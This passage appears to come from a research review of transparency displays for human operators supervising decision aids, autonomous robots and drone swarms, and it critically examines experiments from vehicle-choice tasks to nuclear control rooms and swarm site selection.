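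Another option, which Lyons had proposed, is to explain an aid before the task starts. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) studied this with a simulated ship in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. Participants had to avoid a second ship, and an aid called Caskade advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course. The rules of navigation favoured turning right to pass behind the other ship, but sometimes a left turn was better. In an earlier experiment, people had often rejected advice to turn left, so the researchers changed the aid to take the rules into account and told 72 students that it did.

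The students accepted 61 percent of correct advice to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues compare this with 48 percent in the earlier experiment and attribute the increase to the explanation. But elsewhere in the paper they give the earlier rate for left turns as 63 percent, which would mean no improvement. The two figures may cover different sets of missions. Even if acceptance did rise, the explanation might not be the cause, because the researchers changed the aid's calculations as well as the instructions and compared separate groups of people.

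A higher acceptance rate also does not show good judgement. Overall, the students accepted 72 percent of Caskade's correct advice to turn and 68 percent of its wrong advice. They barely distinguished between the two, although each student received only four wrong recommendations.

In a second experiment, half of 56 students also saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation, as a percentage. It had no significant effect on how often they accepted the advice, how safely they steered or how much they trusted the aid. The percentages may have been too alike to be useful:

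| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Share of advice that was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% |
| Difficult | 65–69% | 59% |

The accuracy of Caskade's advice ranged from 100 percent to little more than 50 percent, while the percentage shown on the screen varied by at most 15 points. Students accepted less advice as the problems got harder, from 81 percent on easy ones to 64 percent on difficult ones, whether or not they saw the percentages. They may have learned from their scores after each turn that Caskade was worse at hard problems, so seeing a percentage between 65 and 80 would have added little.

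### Six experiments combined

After failing to replicate their earlier result, Tatasciore and colleagues combined the two self-selection experiments with four earlier ones from their laboratory. All six compared fixed low and high transparency in the vehicle task. The analysis gave more weight to experiments with more precise results and allowed for the true effect to differ from one experiment to another. On average, the high display had these effects:

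- Sensitivity and hit rates rose.
- Correct rejection rates did not change significantly.
- Participants leaned further towards agreeing with the aid.
- Correct decisions were faster.
- Workload ratings fell, and ratings of trust and usability rose.

The decision-time figures exclude an experiment that varied the time available. The workload, trust and usability figures exclude the first self-selection experiment, which mixed the two displays in one block and so could not collect separate ratings for each.

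This analysis is the best evidence on what the high-transparency display does in this task. It includes the two experiments with disappointing results, which a selective analysis might have dropped. The second provides stronger evidence here than it did alone. Its overall test of sensitivity had just missed significance, but the direct comparison of high with low transparency gave a range of plausible effects that excluded zero.

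The analysis is narrower than its list of benefits suggests. All six experiments come from one laboratory and use much the same screen, so their agreement is weak evidence about other displays. The 2021 experiment in which sensitivity fell cannot be among those analyzed, because sensitivity rose in all four of the earlier experiments included.

Sensitivity rose because participants accepted more good advice. The display's design may help explain this. Its "better" labels and green outlines support a correct recommendation and reassure a participant who was about to reject it. If the aid is wrong, the labels and outlines may point to the wrong vehicle and so repeat the error several times, while the missing storm symbol that would expose the error is much less noticeable. It might work better to have a separate program compare the aid's inputs with the map and highlight any mismatch, but these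 experiments did not test such a display.

### Pressure, practice and students

Operators rarely have only one decision to make. In 2023 the laboratory gave participants a second task alongside the vehicle choices, and in 2024 it put participants under time pressure. High transparency still improved sensitivity in both experiments, again mostly by increasing hits. But Tatasciore and colleagues report that it didn't reduce the harm that time pressure or the second task did to people's use of the advice. An operator under time pressure would still do better with high transparency, but would probably make more mistakes than an operator with more time.

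Most participants were students aged about 20, and some experiments gave them less than an hour of training. They were still improving when the experiments ended. Trained operators might know which conditions the aid tends to miss and check those first. They might also have stopped checking after months of good advice, an effect that a session of two or two and a half hours can't reproduce.

After each mission, the screen showed the students whether they had chosen correctly and whether any recommendation they had received was right, so they could learn within minutes how far to trust the aid. Operators would not get such immediate feedback. An operator who sends the wrong drone may find out hours later, or never, because nobody flies the other drone for comparison.

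## Experiments: supervising robots that act on their own

In the vehicle-choice experiments, a recommendation appeared on the screen and the participant had 25 seconds to accept or reject it. A robot that acts on its own proceeds without waiting for approval. It is usually right, but the operator has to notice when something goes wrong, often while reading messages or watching another robot. Someone who judges recommendations well could still miss a drone drifting off course, because nothing on the screen prompts them to check it.

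This kind of noticing is hard to measure. If experimenters pause the task to ask questions, or have the robot request a decision, they tell participants where to look. Most of the experiments on supervision do one or the other, so they test only part of the operator's job.

### The Autonomous Squad Member

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory call their robotic mule, which accompanies an infantry squad, the Autonomous Squad Member. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, had 45 students watch a simulated version follow a set route on a map. Each student saw one of three displays:

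- **Status:** four icons showed the robot's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications in green, yellow or red.
- **Status and hazards:** the map also had red areas for possible shelling, radio jamming or difficult ground, and green areas where conditions favoured the robot.
- **Status, hazards and forecast:** the shading of each area also showed whether the information was certain, and a second set of icons predicted the robot's condition at the end of the route.

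The students could not control the robot. Over six routes, they answered each of eight questions 18 times.

| Measure | Status | Status and hazards | Status, hazards and forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on four questions that every group could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Score on "Why were the resources reduced?" | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Trust before and after (11 to 77) | 54.6, 52.7 | 57.2, 60.7 | 61.5, 60.1 |
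| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |

The jump from 31 to 86 percent means little, because the status display contained no information about hazards and the correct answer for the group using it was "I don't know". Boyce and colleagues therefore left such questions out of their main comparison. On the four remaining questions, they found a difference between the groups in a combined test, but not on any single question.

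The forecast did not improve the answers, but none of the eight questions was directly about what would happen next. The students also seem to have ignored it. When the experimenters asked which features had been useful, 12 of the 15 students with the forecast display named the current status icons and none named the predicted ones. Boyce and colleagues suspect that the two sets of icons looked too similar.

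Trust rose only among students who saw hazards without the forecast, and this pattern did not appear on a second trust questionnaire. Workload did not differ significantly between the groups. The experiment had 15 students per display, and Boyce and colleagues regard it as a pilot. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* similarly reports that, in two studies of SAT displays, trust increased with transparency but did not rise further when the display added uncertainty.

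In three further experiments, participants watched the robot through a video feed while also looking for threats around it. This is closer to real supervision, although they still could not intervene. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, one of these experiments found better comprehension and projection when the display also showed hazards, constraints and uncertainty. Participants also looked at the display for longer, which may have left less time for the surroundings. The other two experiments found no effect on awareness. One of those two also measured workload and threat detection, and found no effect on them either.

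### The RoboLeader convoy

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 60 people each supervised a simulated convoy of a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. On each of three half-hour missions, a route-planning program called RoboLeader suggested six detours, two of which were wrong.

The program prompted the operator for these decisions, and the simulation paused until the operator made one. But to recognise a wrong suggestion, the operator had to have noticed a message from the commander, such as a report that a hazard on the original route had cleared. Each mission included 12 such updates, mixed with messages for other units, and only two of them required the operator to reject a detour. Meanwhile, the operator had to find hostile people in the camera images without any prompt.

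One group saw only RoboLeader's suggestion. A second group also saw its reason for the suggestion, and a third saw the suggestion, the reason and how many hours old the information was.

| Average per person | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Correct suggestions rejected, of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
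| Right route decisions, of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Hostile targets found | 44.5 | 45.1 | 44.8 |
| False reports of targets | 20.8 | 16.4 | 17.3 |
| Trust (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

Giving the reason raised the correct rejection rate from 46 to 81 percent and left the hit rate at a little over 90 percent. The vehicle-choice experiments usually found the reverse, with transparency mainly raising hits. RoboLeader's errors may have been easier to catch because an operator could compare one short reason with one message from the commander, whereas the Recommender's errors were hard to pick out of a graph.

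People accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions with the most detailed display as with the middle one, although the difference between the two displays was not significant for route decisions as a whole. The number of targets found was almost the same with all three displays. Scores on questions about what would happen next tended to rise with each addition to the display, so the extra detail had some benefit.

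Wright and colleagues think that the age of the information was ambiguous. An operator who reads that a report is four hours old still doesn't know whether it is too old to act on. They also suggest that the extra detail overwhelmed people, but their data give this little support, since people with the most detailed display gave the lowest average ratings for time pressure and frustration. Showing the age may instead have made RoboLeader seem more careful than it was, since trust was highest in that group. The people who caught the most errors trusted RoboLeader least, which is a good reason not to judge such a display by trust ratings.

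Eye tracking showed no difference between the groups in pupil size or in the number and length of fixations (moments when the eye rests on one point). This suggests that the explanations did not add much mental effort, but only 12 people per group had complete data. Wright and colleagues also averaged the measurements over whole missions, so we can't tell from them whether people read the reason before deciding.

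In a second experiment, the map also showed hazards on the suggested detour. Giving RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions, and adding the age again seemed to make them less careful. Individual differences, such as spatial ability, mattered more than in the first experiment. An explanation may therefore be less useful when the operator can already see most of the relevant facts on the map.

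### Navigators and a ship that steers itself

Students supervised the squad robot and the convoy, but researchers have also tested professionals. Van de Merwe's *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023) describes plans for ships that avoid collisions by themselves while an operator ashore monitors them and takes over if necessary. The thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* describes how van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what such an operator needs, then developed displays with the help of five.

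In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret a collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The study used four levels of transparency, which differed in what they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input.

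Suppose the ship's planned action is a right turn, shown as a new course on the chart. The reasoning might be that a ferry is on a collision course and the ship has to give way. The input might include the ferry but not a small fishing boat behind it. A navigator who can see the fishing boat on a camera would know from the input display that the system had missed it, but the planned course alone might look sensible.

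Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without raising workload. Complex traffic generally reduced awareness, increased workload and slowed comprehension. But transparency offset the effect of complexity on Level 2 awareness, so navigators could understand the system's reasoning even in complex traffic.

Navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when the display also showed its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore urge caution about showing reasoning when time is short. The delay would matter more to someone supervising several ships, because reading time counts as interaction time in the fan-out formula. The experiment measured the navigators' understanding only after directing their attention to each situation, so it doesn't show whether they would have looked in time.

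### Nuclear operators and a separate screen

The strongest warning about extra displays comes from experiments with licensed nuclear operators. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson report three experiments with operating crews in full-scope plant simulators. In the first two, automatic programs controlled individual parts of the plant, and the more transparent displays showed the programs' activity beside the parts they controlled. With these displays, operators detected more deviations, responded faster to faults and reported lower workload.

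In the third experiment, a program started up the whole plant by itself. Separate screens listed its current step, its past actions and any alerts. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that operators with these screens detected fewer deviations and carried out fewer checks than operators without them, while awareness and workload did not differ between the groups. The researchers suggest that people struggled to watch the plant and the program at once, and that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant.

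The third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the place where the information appeared, so it is unclear which caused the problem. A drone operator with a map on one screen and explanations on another could face the same problem. It is probably safer to show the reason for a drone's detour beside the drone on the map.

### The review of 17 studies

Van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 papers published between 2000 and January 2021 and kept 17. They sorted these by what the operator had to do:

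| Operator's task | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to proposals | 6 | One study, with mixed results | No change | Decisions often more accurate, response times mixed |
| Supervise and intervene | 5 | Mostly better or unchanged | Mostly lower, higher in one study | Mostly better, but worse in the third nuclear experiment |
| Only monitor | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | One study, with no effect |

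The results favour transparency overall, but the evidence on supervision is thinner than it looks in the table. The gains come from the first two nuclear experiments and from two drone studies by one research group. In the drone studies, operators watched for hazards and took over to avoid them. The display could show a drone's past, present or projected path, and the drone could send messages such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path". These features improved operators' awareness and lowered their workload. But a message like that also prompts the operator to act, so part of the benefit may have come from the alert rather than the explanation.

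The review compares the direction of results but does not combine effect sizes. The studies had between 10 and 176 participants, and many reported too few statistics for a proper pooled analysis. The review excluded technical reports, so it does not cover the Army reports on the first Squad Member experiment and the RoboLeader convoy.

### Two meta-analyses, two conclusions

Unlike van de Merwe's review, a meta-analysis combines the sizes of effects from different studies. In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (2023), Rajabiyazdi sets a new meta-analysis beside one that Sargent, Walter and Wickens published the same year:

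| | Sargent and colleagues | Rajabiyazdi |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 81 | 10 |
| Basis of comparison | Not specified, according to Rajabiyazdi | Displays with and without one type of information |
| Outcomes | Performance, workload, trust and awareness | Task performance |
| Conclusion | Generally favourable | No average improvement established |

Rajabiyazdi found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, but doubted that it made sense to combine them all. The ten-study analysis covers only displays that differed by a single type of information, such as the automation's status, which makes the comparison cleaner but leaves far fewer studies.

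The difference in size alone could explain the different conclusions, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that transparency improves performance by 0.3 standard deviations on average, that the true effect varies between displays with a standard deviation of 0.4, and that each study measures its own effect with a standard error of 0.3. The studies' results then have a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.5. The standard error of their average is 0.5/√10, or 0.16, for ten studies and 0.5/√81, or 0.06, for 81.

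With ten studies, the 95 percent range for the average would run from about −0.01 to 0.61, so the analysis could not rule out zero, even though the benefit is real in this example. With 81 studies, the range would be about 0.19 to 0.41. Even so, about 23 percent of displays would make performance worse. Both conclusions could therefore be correct, but a designer could not tell from either one whether a particular new display will help.

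The larger collection may also look more favourable because it mixes different kinds of displays, or because researchers are more likely to publish positive results. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked the smaller collection for publication bias or study quality. Rajabiyazdi concludes there is little evidence that transparency is a generalizable principle. That is a reasonable reading of the ten studies, but they don't show that transparency has no effect.

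### What a control-room test would need

The results from navigators and nuclear crews are a better guide to control rooms than those from students, because professionals know what normal operation looks like. But the professionals in these experiments knew that researchers were watching them, and they did not have to stay alert through months of uneventful shifts.

The length of a shift also matters. Wright and colleagues excluded three participants who fell asleep during a session with about an hour and a half of training and two hours of missions. That was reasonable in an experiment on explanations, but a display in a real control room also has to work for tired operators.

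Failures are also much rarer in service than in experiments. RoboLeader was wrong every 15 minutes on average, so operators had good reason to keep checking it. If a ship's system failed once in 1,000 hours, 34 navigators who each stood an eight-hour watch every day would supervise it for a total of 272 hours a day, and researchers would see about one failure every four days.

A practical alternative is to give each operator one unannounced failure late in a long watch. Researchers can use only one because operators will be on the lookout after the first. But one failure shows only whether each operator noticed it, so researchers would need about 93 operators for each display to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 70 percent in the share who notice. They would also have to count unnecessary interventions, since operators who constantly interrupt the robots might catch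 more failures but get less done.

Some failures may be impossible for any supervisor to handle. In a presentation, van de Merwe (2023) asks when supervision becomes impossible, and whether people should have to detect that a system has left the conditions it was designed for. The system could alert them instead, although it may also fail to detect this. Van de Merwe also points out that transparency has limited effect without a means of control. A useful test would therefore measure the time from the start of a failure until the operator has corrected it, including the time needed to take over.

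## Experiments: individual and aggregate displays of swarms

Operators in the supervision experiments watched a ship, a squad robot or a small convoy, so the screen could show every machine separately. With several hundred drones, a designer has to choose between an individual display, which draws each drone, and an aggregate display, which summarises the group. Few experiments have compared the two, and most used simulated swarms and people who had never controlled a swarm.

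The most detailed comparison uses the four groups of 200 drones described at the beginning. The first report on it, *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020), concludes that the aggregate display was better. A second report on the same participants, which adds trials with another decision algorithm, concludes that no combination of display and algorithm was best.

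### Four groups looking for a better site

The simulated urban area covers about two square kilometres and has 16 targets, which appear on the map as drones find them, with values between 67 and 100. With the operator's help, each group has to move its hub twice, each time to the most valuable target in range. At any moment a drone is in one of four states:

- **Uncommitted:** it is searching, or waiting in the hub where other drones can recruit it.
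- **Favouring:** it supports one target and tries to recruit others.
- **Committed:** at least 30 percent of the group supports the target.
- **Executing:** support has reached 50 percent and the group is moving. The operator can no longer stop it.

The operator has three commands. "Investigate" makes ten uncommitted drones support a chosen target. "Abandon" makes the group drop a target. "Decide" sends the group to a target immediately, but works only if at least 60 of the group's 200 drones already support that target. Drones receive commands only inside the hub, so those out searching get them only when they return.

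The individual display shows all 800 drones as moving dots, coloured by state. Targets are green boxes, and higher-value targets are brighter. When many drones support a target, the operator can see them flying back and forth between it and the hub.

The aggregate display shows each hub as a box with four quadrants, one for each state, instead of drawing individual drones. A quadrant gets brighter as more drones enter its state. Each target has a green half that shows its value and a blue half that shows how much support it has from the group that supports it most, without identifying that group. On both displays, the operator can open windows with the exact numbers.

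### Two decision algorithms

The consensus algorithm lets the drones choose a target by themselves, much as honeybees choose a nest. Drones get back to the hub sooner from nearby targets, so a mediocre target close to the hub could be chosen before the group has properly considered a better one further away. The algorithm adjusts the timing of the drones' exchanges to offset this advantage. Without an operator, it was 57 percent more accurate on hard decisions (where the best targets are far from the hub) than a version that considered only the targets' value, although it was slower.

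With the baseline algorithm, the drones find and assess targets but can't build a consensus, so the operator has to build support with repeated "investigate" commands and then choose. Starting from no support, six commands are enough to reach the 60 drones that "decide" requires.

Twenty-eight people at Oregon State University used the individual display, and 28 at Vanderbilt University used the aggregate one. During each trial, the experimenters asked 12 questions about the groups and targets without pausing the simulation. Some were about the present state ("What collectives are investigating Target 3?"), some about its meaning, such as which group had majority support for a target, and some about what would happen next. The table gives the averages from both reports:

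| Measure | Individual, consensus | Aggregate, consensus | Individual, baseline | Aggregate, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best target chosen | 75% | 88% | 75% | 93% |
| Best target chosen, hard decisions | 66% | 81% | 61% | 88% |
| Time per decision | 4.3 min | 4.0 min | 5.7 min | 5.3 min |
| Correct answers: present state | 59% | 92% | 80% | 94% |
| Correct answers: meaning | 72% | 88% | 65% | 91% |
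| Correct answers: what comes next | 65% | 90% | 52% | 77% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 62 | 57 | 60 | 51 |
| Frustration (part of workload) | 7.4 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Busy with an action when a question came | 13% | 47% | 28% | 67% |

### What the aggregate display improved

With the consensus algorithm, people using the aggregate display chose the best target in 297 of 336 decisions, compared with 252 for the individual display. They also decided about 20 seconds faster. When the drones worked without an operator, they chose the best target about 74 percent of the time and took 4.8 minutes. People with the individual display therefore saved about half a minute per decision but barely improved accuracy.

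The most likely reason is that the aggregate display shows the two things the decision depends on, a target's value and its support. With the individual display, the operator has to estimate support from streams of dots or open a window. Clutter is a less convincing explanation. According to Roundtree and colleagues' pixel counts, the 800 drones covered only 2.5 percent of the screen, less than two open target windows did. The aggregate display was slightly fuller on average, because people left more windows open.

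Those windows could have produced some of the aggregate display's benefit, since 16 of the 24 questions relied on numbers that only the windows showed. With the consensus algorithm, people using the aggregate display kept the chosen target's window open for 31 percent of the decision time, compared with 22 percent for the individual display. But the windows can't explain all of the benefit, because with the baseline algorithm the aggregate display still led to better decisions and answers, even though people using it kept the window open for less of the time (44 percent, compared with 51 percent).

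The effect on workload is less clear. With the consensus algorithm, total workload did not differ significantly between the displays, but participants rated the aggregate display as more mentally demanding. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that participants had to work harder to understand what a group was doing when they couldn't watch it move. Total workload was significantly lower with the aggregate display only when participants used the baseline algorithm.

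The paper also seems to misread one part of the questionnaire. It reports that people with the individual display rated their own performance higher, at 10.7 compared with 5.1. But the six ratings add up to the total workload, so a higher performance rating must mean that people thought they had done worse, which fits the other results.

Another claim is that the aggregate display suits people of different abilities. People who were better at mentally rotating shapes tended to answer more questions correctly with the individual display, but not with the aggregate display. However, the correlations were weak, and at least half the people using the aggregate display answered every question about the present state correctly. Scores that high would make differences in ability hard to detect.

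### A comparison between two universities

Each university tested only one display, so any difference between the two groups or in how the sessions ran would look like an effect of the display. The groups were similar in age, computer use and spatial ability, but they used different screens, and the Vanderbilt participants had more practice. The Vanderbilt participants also tried a third algorithm, always before the baseline and, for some of them, before the consensus algorithm.

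The statistical tests on decisions also overstate the strength of the evidence. They treat all 672 decisions as independent, although each person made 12 of them with each algorithm. If a few people misunderstood the task, their mistakes would count many times. The tests on the questions are sounder because they use one score per person. With the consensus algorithm, people answered 90 percent of the questions correctly overall when they used the aggregate display and 65 percent when they used the individual one. The difference between the universities would have to be considerable to explain all of this large gap.

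### Why no combination was best

Each of the four combinations in the table is best on at least one measure. People decided fastest with the aggregate display and the consensus algorithm. They were most accurate, and reported the lowest workload, with the aggregate display and the baseline. They were least busy with the individual display and the consensus algorithm, and least frustrated with the individual display and the baseline.

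Much of the conflict comes from the algorithms. The consensus algorithm keeps running while the operator thinks, which saves time but allows a group to reach 50 percent support for the wrong target before anyone intervenes. The baseline does nothing until the operator has built enough support. With the aggregate display, operators made 15 more correct decisions out of 336 when using the baseline, but each decision took about 80 seconds longer. The added accuracy could justify the delay when searching for a place to land, but might not when a fire is spreading.

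The algorithms also affected how well people understood the groups. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that the baseline algorithm made people more aware of what the groups were currently doing because they had to direct the groups themselves. People were better at predicting what would happen next with the consensus algorithm, perhaps because they expected it to favour the most valuable target. With the baseline, future support for a target also depended on commands they hadn't yet given.

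Everyone used the consensus algorithm before the baseline, so practice may have affected this comparison. But practice alone can't explain the pattern, because people with the individual display were no more accurate the second time.

The best amount of control may also depend on how reliable the drones' information is. Roundtree and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar task, in which a ring around the hub showed the directions the robots had taken. The robots did best with little human influence when their information about the sites was reliable, and with a lot when it was inaccurate or incomplete. An operator would therefore need to see how reliable the information is before deciding whether to leave the drones alone.

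No combination of algorithm and display was best overall. With both algorithms, however, operators made more accurate decisions and answered questions better at all three levels of situation awareness when they used the aggregate display. The results therefore support using the aggregate display for choosing sites, but they don't show which algorithm is better for that task.

### Predicting where a swarm will go

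The aggregate display worked well for choosing a site because the operator didn't need to know where individual drones were. In an experiment by Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), which Roundtree and colleagues summarise, position was the whole task. People had to predict the future state of a moving swarm from one of four displays:

- **Every robot:** the position and heading of each one.
- **Centre and ellipse:** an ellipse around the middle of the swarm.
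- **Edge leaders:** only selected robots at the edge.
- **Spaced leaders:** only selected robots spread evenly through the swarm.

People predicted the swarm's spatial properties most accurately when the display showed every robot or the ellipse. The ellipse was preferable when the radio link could carry little data, because drawing it takes only five numbers (two for the centre, two for the length and width, and one for the angle), whereas showing the positions and headings of 200 robots takes 600. The ellipse reduces the data sent over the link only if the robots can compute it among themselves.

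Predictions were less accurate with the two leader displays than with a summary, even though the leader displays used real positions. A few robots may not be typical of the rest. Roundtree and colleagues think that leaders might work better in tasks with a particular goal, such as choosing a site, but this has not been tested.

Aggregate displays have also done worse than individual ones. Roundtree and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own in which people had to guide a swarm to some places and keep it away from others. People with aggregate displays performed worse, with or without obstacles. A likely reason is that this task requires seeing the gaps between robots as much as the position of the group. When an outline of the swarm covers a forbidden area, it doesn't show whether any robots are inside the area or whether they are passing on both sides.

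### A preference for heat maps

A heat map, or density map, keeps more of the swarm's shape than an ellipse does. Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming*, showed 100 people two 35-second videos of 50 simulated drones, first as black dots and then as a heat map. People gave the heat map ratings about 15 percent higher for both usability and acceptance. They then said which display they would prefer in various situations:

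| Situation | Individual drones | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Larger swarm | 21 | 79 |
| Little time | 28 | 72 |
| Showing motion and coverage | 31 | 69 |
| Limited communication | 43 | 57 |
| Transparency to the operator | 44 | 56 |
| Detecting errors | 74 | 26 |

The differences for limited communication and transparency could be due to chance. The other four were clear, and they fit the idea that aggregate displays are better for an overview and individual displays for finding faults. But participants only gave opinions about short videos, without having to find an error, work under time pressure or give a command. They also always saw the heat map second, when they already knew what kind of movement to expect.

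### When drones talk only to their neighbours

Divband Soorati and colleagues then built a separate interface with heat maps for a search by 15 simulated drones. Drones can exchange information only with neighbours, and the operator can communicate only with drones that come within range. Each drone has two maps, and so does the operator. The belief map shows where a disaster seems to be, and the confidence map shows how certain the information is for each place. When two drones meet, they combine their maps.

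The operator uses the confidence map to control the swarm as well as to watch it. Drones head for areas with low confidence, so lowering an area's value attracts them and raising it keeps them away. The command spreads as drones meet, and takes 100 to 200 steps of a 1,000-step simulation to influence most of the swarm. Drones that haven't yet received the command for a no-fly zone may still cross it. An operator who sees the zone marked on the map could easily assume that every drone is already avoiding it.

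The shared map also had an unintended effect on the search. Drones often fly past the operator, so the operator's map always showed high confidence for the surrounding area. Newly arrived drones copied that confidence and explored the area less than the rest. An aggregate map that feeds back into the swarm can therefore change the behaviour it is supposed to display.

Fifteen computer scientists tried the interface, giving targets to the swarm as a whole in one task and to individual drones in another. Both methods produced a more accurate map of a moving disaster than the drones produced on their own, with almost no difference between the two. Divband Soorati and colleagues argue that controlling drones one by one takes much more mental effort. This is plausible, but they report no workload measurements, and individual control was still manageable with only 15 drones.

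### Several operators, one group of robots

When several people share robots, each also needs to know what the others are doing. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* tested this with 18 students, who worked in pairs to move objects with nine real wheeled robots. Each pair played four eight-minute games on tablets. In one game, the interface gave no information about the robots' status or the partner's actions. The other three used the versions described earlier, with labels on the robots, panels at the edges of the screen, or both.

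Students liked the combined version best, and it gave them the best idea of what their partner intended. But they understood the robots' status best with labels alone, and rated panels alone highest for trust. The paper calls the combined version the overall winner based on a count of rankings, which gave it 43.5 points, labels 40, panels 39 and no information 17.5. The three versions with information scored far above the one without but close to each other, so the count is weak evidence about which kind is best.

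Pairs' scores in the game did not differ significantly between the versions. Scores rose from game to game as the students learned, which could have hidden an effect. The students were also in the same room as the robots and could look at them, so the "no information" version handicapped them less than it would a remote operator.

*On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli, 2021) removed that advantage by moving a similar game to a simulation that people controlled through a web browser. Its two studies had 48 participants in total. In the first, 14 people used the four versions of the display, and another 14 tried four ways of communicating: not at all, only by talking over a video call, only through the interface, or both ways. The second study reduced how often the picture updated, sometimes by different amounts for different operators.

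When operators receive updates at different times, they face a problem that a single operator doesn't have. If two people send the same robot to different places, the software applies the last command. An operator whose picture is several seconds old may therefore cancel a partner's command without having seen it. A display for several operators should show who last commanded each robot and how old each person's picture is. With 200 drones, it would make more sense to show this by group.

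### Operators without a view from above

All the displays of large swarms described so far give the operator a map. *Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness* (Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues, 2016) studied operators who had none. The simulated robots were supposed to gather in one place, but walls kept them in separate clusters. The operator could interact with only one robot at a time and influence others near it.

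Untrained people with this restricted view barely changed the result. Expert operators with the same view brought 85 percent of the robots together, and untrained people who could see the whole area from above brought together 90 percent. The commands were therefore good enough for the task, and the main difficulty was knowing where the robots were. The experts had learned to work out some of what the overhead view would have shown them. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments with novices, since trained operators may get more from a poor display than students do.

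### Aggregate displays for decisions, individual ones for faults?

These experiments suggest using an aggregate display to make decisions about the group and an individual display to find faults. The evidence for the aggregate display is fairly good for choosing among sites and predicting the movement of a whole swarm, but the experiment on avoiding areas shows that it doesn't extend to every group task. The evidence for using an individual display to find faults is mostly the opinion of 74 people who watched two short videos. None of these experiments measured how quickly people found a faulty drone with each display.

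An unplanned fault in the simulation with four groups provides a small piece of evidence. A few drones sometimes got lost when their hub moved, never received the order to abandon a target, and may have kept exploring it. People with the aggregate display could open a window and see that an abandoned target still had some support. Roundtree and colleagues think this led some of them to repeat the "abandon" command, which had no further effect. People with the individual display could see drones still flying to the target, although they may have been confused too.

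In that case, both displays showed a sign of the fault without an explanation. Roundtree and colleagues recommend showing zero support as soon as the operator gives the command, and hiding lost drones after a while. That would stop the pointless commands, but it would also remove the only sign that drones were missing. A line such as "4 drones have not received this order" would prevent the confusion without hiding the fault.

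People may not find such drones more easily among 800 moving dots. A stray dot in an empty part of the map might stand out, but a drone that had stopped inside a crowd probably wouldn't. The advantage of individual displays may also disappear in larger swarms. Roundtree and colleagues doubt that people could still read the movement of more than 10,000 robots. To settle the question, researchers would have to assign people to displays at random, make some drones fail in different ways, and record how many failures people noticed and how quickly.

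The choice of display also depends on what the operator has to find out. In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) analysed the operator's goals in a target search to decide what a tablet interface should show. Thirty-one people then used the tablet to guide a swarm past three types of hazard. The study tested a complete interface, so it doesn't show whether individual or aggregate displays are better, but its method would lead to different displays for choosing a site and for finding a stuck drone.

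Divband Soorati and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise, with a heat map as the main display and a view of individual drones for diagnosis. But the operator has to know when to switch. In the vehicle-choice experiments, students asked for the fuller display on only about 40 percent of missions, and an operator whose heat map looks normal has even less reason to ask. So the software would have to mark stragglers and missing drones on the heat map itself.

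## Experiments: swarm size, image quality and workload

The comparisons of individual and aggregate displays kept the number of drones fixed and changed how the screen showed them. Other researchers have varied the sharpness of the images or the number of robots. Some have also built software that responds when sensors suggest that the operator is overloaded or has missed something.

### Better images on request

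*The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment in which 120 people each supervised simulated drones searching a park for casualties. The paper calls the drones a swarm, although the operator and an allocation program assigned their search areas. When a drone flew near a possible casualty, it sent back a low-quality image, and the operator decided whether the image showed a person or a decoy, such as an animal.

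One group had only these images. The other could also request a high-quality image, but then had to wait while a free drone flew from the hub to the spot and back. Everyone completed two eight-minute missions, one with eight targets to find and one with 12.

| Measure | Low-quality images only | High-quality images on request |
|---|---|---|
| Images classified | 720 | 656 |
| Classified correctly | 524 (73%) | 570 (87%) |
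| Casualties dismissed as something else | 83 | 49 |
| Decoys taken for casualties | 113 | 37 |
| Casualties found and recognised, 8-target mission | 66% | 63% |
| Casualties found and recognised, 12-target mission | 60% | 58% |
| Workload | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Trust | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The group with the option reported more workload and more trust, but did not identify significantly more casualties. Abioye and colleagues conclude that drones with sophisticated sensors may not make an operator more productive. Alternatively, this task may not have needed the extra detail, because people could already recognise casualties in the poor images.

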